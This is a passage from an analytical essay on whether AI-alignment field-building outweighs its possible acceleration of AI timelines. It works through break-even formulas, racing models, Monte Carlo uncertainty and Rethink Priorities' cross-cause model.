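In the model, p(t) stays the same whatever funders do. Someone could move every date in the forecast a year earlier and see how far U falls, which would put a value on a year lost to outside causes. But the model can't attribute that loss to a grant, because no grant in it shortens the timeline. A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), estimates the value of learning the right timeline, but funders still can't change that timeline. A funder who moves from near-certainty in medium timelines to near-certainty in short ones, and changes plans accordingly, gains about 40% in U. A public calculator, *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI*, also treats progress in AI and progress in safety as independent, an approximation that its developer calls "vastly inaccurate".

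Cook and Corlouer suggested making the forecast depend on influence, p(t, I(t)), so that more influence could delay AGI. They expected this to matter little for short timelines. They also noted that spending on AI risk might speed up AI by drawing attention to it, but expected this effect to be small too.

To judge field-building, spending must be able to bring the date forward as well. Let a(t) be the number of years of acceleration that spending has caused by time t. An AGI that would have arrived at t + a(t) now arrives at t, so the forecast becomes

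p(t + a(t)) × (1 + a′(t))

where a′(t) is the rate at which acceleration builds up, and the second factor keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Each grant then adds to research and may also take time away. The new input is the number of days lost per million dollars, which people have so far only guessed.

Under the research equation, lost time would be hard to replace. If research spending is constant for five years and little research goes out of date, the new research is 5 × x^0.3, where x is yearly spending. If one of the five years is lost, yearly spending has to rise 2.1-fold to produce the same amount. The exponent of 0.3 works like the crowding exponent λ. If money and headcount rise together, a field of 600 needs about 660 more people to make up for the lost year, compared with 150 in the product model.

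The date does depend on what people do in Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan models the period from an AI that automates software engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from an AI Futures Project scenario and uses them only as an illustration. Companies decide how much of their computing power goes to capabilities research. Cutting that share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period from 18 to 22.1 months. The delay is fairly short because computing power keeps growing. Starting from full speed, one extra month lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

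Safety research has its own equation in a related paper, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). If k is the share of computing power spent on safety, relative to the usual 5%, safety knowledge builds up at a speed of

0.5 + 0.5√k

Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, since companies learn something just by watching their models in use. Even if a company puts all its computing power into safety, so that k is 20, it learns only 2.74 times as fast. On these assumptions, no amount of safety computing can replace more than about 11 of the 18 months.

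Smaller losses are easier to make up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking computing power for safety from customers, which delays nothing, with taking it from capabilities research. With a modest limit on how much service customers lose, taking computing power only from them lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capabilities research lowers it by less than one more percentage point. With a higher limit, slowing capabilities research becomes more attractive, because customers have less and less computing power to spare.

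These models connect safety work to time, but they measure that work in computing power and cover only the last stretch before transformative AI. The product model is still the easiest place to start for a field made up of human researchers.

### The break-even formula

Let s be the share of today's alignment field that wouldn't be there without early field-building, and let a be the number of years that field-building took off the timeline. With it, N people have T years left. Without it, (1 − s) × N people would have T + a years left. The two histories contain the same amount of research from now on if

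N × T = (1 − s) × N × (T + a)

which gives

a = T × s ÷ (1 − s)

With five years left, a share of 20% justifies 1.25 years of acceleration. In the running example, 600 people working for five years do 3,000 researcher-years of work, and so do 480 people working for 6.25 years. A share of 50% justifies five years of acceleration, since 300 people would need ten years to do the same amount of work.

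The formula also works the other way round. To justify a years of acceleration, early field-building must have supplied a share of

s = a ÷ (T + a)

Forum guesses about the actual acceleration range from months to more than a decade. An acceleration of three months requires a share of about 5%, five years requires 50%, and ten years requires 67%.

The share s should leave out people who would have found their way to alignment research anyway once AI became impressive, perhaps a few years later. Nearly everyone in the field learned from someone who was there earlier, so counting all of them could put s close to 100%. The formula would then allow almost any acceleration. At a share of 90%, it allows 45 years.

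The same reasoning applies to acceleration. If others would soon have founded similar AI companies, a is small, just as s is small if others would soon have founded a similar alignment field. A defender of field-building can't assume that AI companies were inevitable while the alignment field depended on a few pioneers, and a critic can't assume the reverse. There may be good reasons to treat the two differently, such as the money to be made from AI, which would draw people into capabilities but not into alignment, but anyone who relies on that difference needs to argue for it.

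The formula leaves out research that the field has already done. Suppose, for illustration, that the field has done 1,500 researcher-years of work, that early field-building supplied the same share of it, and that it is as useful as future work. This past work equals 2.5 years of work by the present 600 people, so T rises from five to 7.5 and the break-even points rise to 1.9 and 7.5 years. For those who think most early alignment research was a dead end, T stays at five.

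### What moves the break-even point

The table shows how the answer changes when each assumption varies on its own. All the figures are illustrative and start from 600 people with five years left. The last two columns give the years of acceleration at which early field-building breaks even.

| Assumption | Supplied 20% of the field | Supplied 50% of the field |
|---|---:|---:|
| Product model, constant field | 1.25 | 5.0 |
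| Crowding (λ = 0.5) | 0.59 | 2.1 |
| Research takes at least two years | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Research takes at least four years | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Field grows 21% a year with the calendar, recruits bring in nobody | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Field grows 21% a year, members' recruiting causes all of it | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Research becomes ten times as valuable by the end, early time lost | 4.9 | 19.5 |
| Research becomes ten times as valuable by the end, late time lost | 0.49 | 2.0 |
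| AI does the work of 10,000 researchers in the last three months, earlier time lost | 1.25 | 5.0 |
| The same AI labour, time lost from those three months | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| One person can supervise four AI researchers in the last three months, earlier time lost | 1.5 | 6.0 |

Serial work makes lost time more harmful. If every line of research needs four years before it can succeed, only one of the five remaining years can produce a success, so 1.25 years of acceleration would be far too much. If the minimum is instead 25 years, no line can succeed in the five that remain, so the people added by early field-building made no difference. Any acceleration of less than 20 years did no harm either, but a longer one would have removed the chance of success.

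Growth in the field lowers the break-even point for early field-building, but recruiting by the people it brought in partly offsets this. If early field-building supplied 120 of today's 600 people and they recruit nobody else, the break-even point is 0.40 years. If they also produce their share of future growth, it is 0.75 years.

Both figures assume that the size of the field depends on the date. If people instead join because AI has become more impressive, and recruits bring in nobody else, the break-even points are 1.25 and five years, the same as for a field of constant size. This is because, without the acceleration, the field would have spent the extra years at its present size or smaller, before better AI made it grow.

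The result depends more on when the lost time fell than on anything else in the table. Suppose research becomes ten times as valuable over the next five years, as AI systems come to resemble the ones that matter. If field-building sped up AI years ago, when research was worth little, a 20% share justifies losing almost five years. If it instead cut time from the end, when research is worth most, the same share justifies losing less than six months.

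AI labour makes this contrast larger. If AI systems will do the same work whether or not early field-building happened, their work cancels out of the comparison, and the break-even point stays at 1.25 years as long as the time was lost before the automated period. But if the automated period itself is shorter, early field-building that supplied 20% of the field breaks even at only about three weeks. That figure rises to a year and a half when AI systems need human supervision, because each person the field gained is then worth more.

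Crowding and growth through recruiting together cut the 1.25 years to 0.46. Multiplying their separate reductions would give 0.35, but the effects don't simply multiply, as was also true for the exchange rate.

Gan's learning formula gives even lower figures. If AI companies would use half as much computing power for safety without early field-building, they would still learn at 85% of the usual speed and would need 21 months to gain the safety knowledge they now gain in 18. Field-building then justifies only about three months of acceleration, compared with 18 in the product model. Much of the difference comes from assuming that half of the learning happens without dedicated effort.

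### One more company in the race

Most acceleration that happened years ago removed time from the early years, which favours early field-building. The exception is a change that lasts until powerful AI is built, such as an extra company competing to build it. Critics say the alignment community helped bring about several such companies.

In Gan's racing model, a company that slows down risks losing customers to its rivals but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, so the race is faster when there are more companies. The final period, when AI systems can do much of the research, lasts 18 months with three companies and 27.7 months with two. If early field-building is the reason there are three companies instead of two, it shortened this period by 9.7 months, or 0.81 years.

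The table suggests that in the product model, a 20% share of the field more than makes up for losing 0.81 years. If late research is ten times as valuable, a 20% share is no longer enough, but a 50% share is. If the lost months would have included the work of 10,000 AI researchers, neither share comes close to making up for them.

The ten-month estimate is no better established than the other estimates of acceleration. Gan set the strength of competition so that three companies would race at the assumed speed, then removed one. The companies are also identical, and each spends 5% of its computing power on safety. This excludes the main argument for founding a safety-minded company, that it will be more careful than the others or make them more careful. And if a different third company would have taken its place, early field-building caused none of that acceleration.

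### The danger of mixing sources

With a model that has this many parts, people may be tempted to take each input from whichever source has published one. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts the value of a year at one percentage point of risk, and Hazem's career calculator gives the value of a researcher as about 1.9 in 100 million. Dividing the first by the second gives an exchange rate of about 530,000 researchers per year of timeline. At that rate, offsetting one lost day would take more than 1,400 recruits, over twice the number of technical researchers counted in the field in 2025.

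The calculator's own assumptions give a very different answer. They include a field of 1,100 people, who do 1,100 researcher-years of work in a year. A new graduate does the equivalent of 1.7 years of average work before AGI arrives, and the calculator counts only 30% of that as additional, which leaves 0.51 years. The exchange rate is 1,100 ÷ 0.51, or about 2,160 new graduates per year of timeline.

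Even this isn't fully consistent, because the calculator's total of about 15,000 researcher-years is based on a growing field. By 2033 the field would have nearly 4,000 people, and a year at the end would be worth about 7,800 graduates.

| Source of the inputs | Points of risk removed by a year | Points removed by a recruit | Recruits per year of timeline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| McAleese for the year, the calculator for the recruit | 1 | 0.0000019 | 530,000 |
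| The calculator for both, constant field | 0.0041 | 0.0000019 | 2,160 |
| The calculator for both, growing field | 0.0147 | 0.0000019 | 7,800 |

The recruit is the same in all three rows, so the whole difference comes from the year. McAleese starts with a 50% risk of catastrophe, and his year removes a fiftieth of it. The calculator starts with a 0.75% risk, and a year at the end of its growing field also removes about a fiftieth. The two sources nearly agree on the share of the risk that a year of research removes, but their starting risks differ by a factor of 67. The mixed calculation wrongly presents that gap as a difference between years and people.

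Consistency matters more than precision here. Correcting Hazem's 0.75% to 25% raises the value of a recruit 33-fold, which lowers the mixed exchange rate from 530,000 to about 16,000. In the two consistent calculations, the value of a year also rises 33-fold, so the rates stay at 2,160 and 7,800.

Combining other sources can give a more reasonable-looking figure that is still wrong. In Cook and Corlouer's model, $400 million raises the chance of success by 1.5 percentage points. Combined with McAleese's one point per year, this gives a price of about $270 million for a year of timeline. But Cook put the chance of failure at 90% if AGI arrived immediately, while McAleese put it at 50%, and the model also discounts later success.

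Anyone can check for this mistake by changing the assumed level of risk everywhere it appears. If a year helps only by allowing more research, and the timeline is fixed, the exchange rate shouldn't change.

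## How uncertain inputs change the sign of the answer

Even when the inputs are consistent with each other, they are mostly guesses, and small changes in them can turn a good programme into a harmful one. Suppose a training programme adds 30 alignment researchers and brings transformative AI 30 days closer. At 311 added researchers per year of timeline, offsetting the lost days takes about 26 researchers, so the programme has a net gain of about four. If it brings AI 36 days closer, offsetting the loss takes about 31 researchers and the programme does harm. The net effect is a small difference between two larger quantities, so a 20% change in either the number of researchers added or the acceleration can reverse it, and guesses about acceleration can easily differ by a factor of five.

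### Ranges in place of single numbers

A Monte Carlo model replaces each input's single value with a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The results show the programme's average effect and the share of runs in which it does good. Cook tested the spending model this way.

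The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose a programme's median benefit is 20 recruits, and the median number needed to offset its acceleration is 10. Suppose also that both are lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution suits quantities estimated by multiplying several guesses, such as acceleration. If the logarithm of the number needed has a standard deviation of 1.5, there is a 90% chance that the true number is within a factor of about 12 of the median, or between about 1 and 118 recruits.

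If benefit and cost are independent, the chance that the programme does good is

Φ(ln 2 ÷ √(σ_b² + σ_c²))

where σ_b and σ_c are the log standard deviations of the benefit and the cost, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The average of a lognormal quantity is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), so a wider range raises the average even if the median stays the same. The table keeps σ_b at 1.5 and widens only the range for the cost.

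| | Cost has σ = 1.5 | Cost has σ = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that the programme does good | 63% | 61% |
| Average benefit, in recruits | 62 | 62 |
| Average cost, in recruits | 31 | 74 |
| Average benefit ÷ average cost | 2.0 | 0.83 |
| Average net effect, in recruits | +31 | −12 |

The average effect turns negative once σ_c passes about 1.91, though the chance of doing good hardly changes. At a σ_c of 1.8, the harm from acceleration is probably within a factor of 19 of its median, and at 2 it is probably within a factor of 27. Nobody knows their own uncertainty about acceleration well enough to say whether their σ_c is 1.8 or 2.

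### What the worst cases contribute

When σ is 2, the worst 1% of cases account for 37% of the average harm, and the worst 5% account for 64%. A programme that usually shortens the timeline by a few days can therefore have a negative average effect because of a small chance that one of its graduates founds a leading AI company.

The result also depends on how much weight we give such extreme cases. If we cap both the benefit and the loss at the level that only 2.5% of cases exceed, the average benefit is 51 recruits and the average loss is 48, so the programme looks good again.

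Rare cases also make short simulations unreliable. With 1,000 draws, the typical error in the average is about 18 recruits, which is larger than the true average loss of 12. Most short runs include too few very large losses, so they tend to make the programme look better than it is.

### Inputs that move together

Simple Monte Carlo models draw each input independently, but the inputs may be correlated. For example, someone who expects AI soon may also think it more dangerous, because there is less time to prepare.

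Suppose a programme adds ten researchers to a field that stays at 600 people without it, but shortens the timeline by 30 days. The field loses about 30 researcher-years if two years are left, and gains about 50 if ten years are left. Suppose also that the two timelines are equally likely, that the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 5%, and that a researcher-year removes ten times as much risk in the 50% case as in the 5% case.

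If timeline and risk are independent, the programme gains on average the equivalent of about 5 researcher-years done under high risk. If the short timeline always comes with the high risk, the programme loses about 13 on average, even though each input has the same range as before. The average gain becomes a loss when the chance that a short timeline comes with high risk exceeds about 65%. That chance is 50% if timeline and risk are independent.

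### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities released a model that compares spending on global health, animal welfare and existential risk, and includes the possibility that a project does harm. By default it takes 150,000 samples. For a project on existential risk, each sample randomly draws whether the project has any effect, whether the effect is good, and whether a catastrophe happens. In many samples the project changes nothing, because no catastrophe was coming or because one happens anyway. In a few it saves humanity, and in others it causes an extinction that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

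By default, a small project on AI misalignment has a 96.4% chance of no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk of extinction and a 30% chance that it raises it. A harmful effect is 30% as large as a beneficial one. The table shows the results of these settings and of some illustrative changes to them.

| Change to the defaults | Chance of helping | Chance of harm | Average effect, as a share of the full benefit |
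|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.5% | 1.1% | +2.2% |
| Effects twice as likely, 55% of them good | 4.0% | 3.2% | +3.0% |
| Harm as large as the benefit | 2.5% | 1.1% | +1.4% |
| Harm three times as large as the benefit | 2.5% | 1.1% | −0.7% |
| Only 20% of effects good | 0.7% | 2.9% | −0.1% |

The chance of no effect changes the size of the average but never its sign. With the other inputs at their defaults, the sign flips if the harm is more than 2.3 times as large as the benefit. That ratio is well within the range critics of field-building have in mind when they point to recruits who start AI companies.

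The model's developers tried to base its defaults on expert opinion, but they couldn't agree on the values and told readers to put very little trust in them. When Shiller, one of the developers, wrote an overview of the model for the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why a project costing over $8 billion was more likely to do nothing than the small one. A developer agreed with the objection. In another comment, a team member suggested that the large project should perhaps have a higher chance of some effect but a lower chance of a good one, because billions of dollars would probably "shake things up". The second row of the table shows a change of this kind to the small project, which raises the average by about a third and triples the chance of harm.

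When the model includes the far future, its average for existential risk projects swings between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilizes only after billions of samples. This is partly because the projects' effects are so small. By default, the small project lowers existential risk by between 0.000001 and 0.000055. If those figures apply when the project succeeds, a run of 150,000 samples contains on average fewer than 0.25 cases in which the project determines whether humanity survives. A billion samples contain about 30 to 1,600 such cases.

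Drawing more samples doesn't fix a model that leaves out a connection between its inputs. Rethink Priorities warns that the expected value of projects might be massively negative if they are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would have spread quickly through space.

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations among causes. The model estimates each fund's effects over six time periods and under eight attitudes to risk, some of which give harm extra weight. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that as a fund receives more money, the model lowers its estimate of the fund's overall effectiveness without distinguishing a falling chance of success from a rising chance of harm. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of helping and no chance of harm. Expanding it might cut the chance of helping to 25%, or might add a 25% chance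 of doing equal harm. Either change halves the expected benefit, but only the second should worry someone who mainly wants to avoid making things worse.

The newer model also can't be used to evaluate a training programme directly. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, it leaves out efforts to increase the number of people working on important causes, as well as indirect effects such as acceleration.

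### Spreadsheets that leave out harm

The commenter who criticised the career calculator for leaving out harm believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell. They also suspected that work on current models was crowding out more important research.

The calculator's author suggested assuming that each doubling of safety research staff has a 90% chance of lowering AI risk by 10% and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%. This is better than assuming no harm, but it lowers the estimated value of a career by only about a fifth. The average would become negative only if the harm were about nine times as large as the benefit or about equally likely.

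The repair also ties harm to the number of safety staff, but the harm critics describe comes through lost time, which is easier to see when counted separately. In the running example with growth, an alignment recruit offsets about 28 hours of acceleration, while a capabilities researcher as influential as Christiano thought he was would shorten the timeline by about five and a half days. If a recruit has a 10% chance of becoming that kind of capabilities researcher and otherwise does alignment research, recruiting them is still worthwhile on average, but if the chance is above about 18%, it does net harm.

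It also matters whether the 10% applies to each project separately or to the whole field. If 100 similar projects each have their own 10% chance of doing harm, the good ones will almost certainly outweigh the bad. But if the 10% is the chance that safety research in general does more harm by speeding up AI than it does good, then all 100 projects could be harmful at once, and a funder can't reduce that risk by spreading money among them.

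The commenter wasn't sure about the proposed numbers and thought it mattered more that anyone starting a career in AI safety be able to explain why safety work has done harm in the past and how they will avoid repeating it.

### Finding the inputs that matter

A sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain inputs the sign depends on. The simplest kind changes one input at a time, holds the others at their central values, and finds the value at which the sign flips.

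Suppose 100 graduates of a programme become alignment researchers, and 40% of them wouldn't have done so otherwise. Suppose also that the programme brings transformative AI 30 days closer, and that a year of timeline is worth 311 recruits. The net gain is 100 × 0.4 − 311 × 30/365, or about 14 recruits. The ranges in the table are illustrative.

| Input | Central value | Range | Net effect across the range, in recruits | Sign flips at |
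|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Graduates who become researchers | 100 | 90 to 110 | +10 to +18 | 64 |
| Share who wouldn't have done so otherwise | 40% | 23% to 70% | −3 to +44 | 26% |
| Days of acceleration | 30 | 10 to 90 | +31 to −37 | 47 |
| Recruits worth one year | 311 | 120 to 800 | +30 to −26 | 487 |

A more accurate count of graduates isn't worth much effort because it can't change the sign. The number of days of acceleration matters most. The sign changes at an exchange rate of 487, and growth and strong crowding together give a rate of 486, so if crowding is strong, this programme probably does no net good.

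Changing one input at a time can make a result look more robust than it is. The programme still gains about six recruits if the share of graduates who wouldn't have joined otherwise is 32% instead of 40%, and about eight if the acceleration is 38 days instead of 30, but the gain disappears if both are true.

Suppose the number of graduates is fixed and the other three inputs vary at the same time, with their ranges treated as 90% ranges of lognormal distributions. The programme then does good in 68% of cases and gains about five recruits on average. This assumes that the number of lost days is unrelated to the value of each day. The two could be related, because an extra company in the AI race could take many days off the end of the timeline, when days are worth most. If the logarithms of the two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the programme still does good in 65% of cases but loses about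 three recruits on average. The average turns negative at a correlation of about 0.3, and nobody has tried to estimate the actual correlation.

One input to Rethink Priorities' newer model matters less than people expect. The model cuts the estimated effectiveness of work outside AI by 40%, because advances in AI may make that work irrelevant. The 40% came from informal conversations and the staff's own judgement. In a discussion of the model, a reader thought this might be too low, but raising it to 90% moves little extra money to AI work, partly because some of the model's attitudes to risk still count against long shots.

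The weight given to effects more than 500 years away matters far more. Any weight clearly above zero gives projects on existential risk a very large score, positive or negative. Rethink Priorities told another reader that a very risk-averse donor who gives that period a weight of only 1% might avoid funds with a high enough chance of raising existential risk.

### Acting on an unstable sign

The standard advice is to choose the action with the highest expected value. In the lognormal example with the wider cost range, that means cancelling a programme that has a 61% chance of doing good. This follows if rare disasters count in proportion to their size and likelihood, but it makes the decision depend on the part of the distribution people know least about.

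Others would rather build caution into the decision. Clatterbuck's (2024) talk about work at Rethink Priorities, *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes three kinds of risk aversion. People who want to avoid the worst outcomes give extra weight to catastrophes. People who want to make a difference dislike spending money on something that does nothing or backfires. People averse to ambiguity dislike bets whose odds they don't know.

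Of these attitudes, wanting to avoid the worst usually favours work to prevent extinction, while the other two favour projects with well-understood effects, such as global health. But all three count against a project with a high chance of backfiring. With the cross-cause model's default values, harm would have to count nearly eight times as much as benefit for the small AI project to look bad. For a project that helps 55% of the time when it has an effect, and whose backfires do half as much harm as its successes do good, a weight of about two and a half is enough.

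Clatterbuck became more averse to ambiguity while doing this work, because so much of the estimated value depended on precise settings for things she knew nothing about. That is an equally good reason to distrust large positive and large negative estimates. Critics who say a programme has shortened the timeline by years also rely on a number that nobody has measured.

Another option is to choose actions that are unlikely to backfire. Clatterbuck's clearest example is protective equipment against pandemics, which is useful in ordinary times and hard to imagine causing an extinction. Searching for dangerous viruses might prevent more harm, but someone could misuse the findings. For AI, she tentatively considers governance and evaluations safe and building new agentic capabilities risky. Evaluations may still carry some risk, given the complaint that METR's chart attracts investors.

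A training programme could apply this by turning away applicants who seem likely to join or found companies that build powerful AI. Suppose this halves the benefit in the lognormal example but removes three quarters of the harm. The average net effect rises from a loss of 12 recruits to a gain of 12, and the chance of doing good rises from 61% to 71%. The outcome also depends less heavily on avoiding a rare disaster.

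The last option is to do more research before deciding. In the lognormal example, running the programme regardless loses an average of 12 recruits, and never running it gains nothing. If funders could learn its true effect in advance and run it only when it does good, they would gain an average of 47. They can't learn that much, but recognising the worst 5% of cases in advance and cancelling the programme in those would still gain an average of 32.

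Rethink Priorities makes a similar case for better modelling, but exaggerates it. It says that a 0.001% improvement in how well a funder allocates hundreds of millions of dollars could justify a million-dollar study. For the $200 million its fund assumes, that improvement is worth $2,000. A million-dollar study would have to improve spending by 0.5% to justify its cost, which is a modest target if better information can change the sign of a whole programme's estimated effect.

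Finding the worst 5% of cases also takes time. If it delayed the lognormal programme by a year, recruits would have four years to work instead of five, and the average gain would fall from 32 recruits to about 20. That is still better than running the programme without the research or not running it at all.
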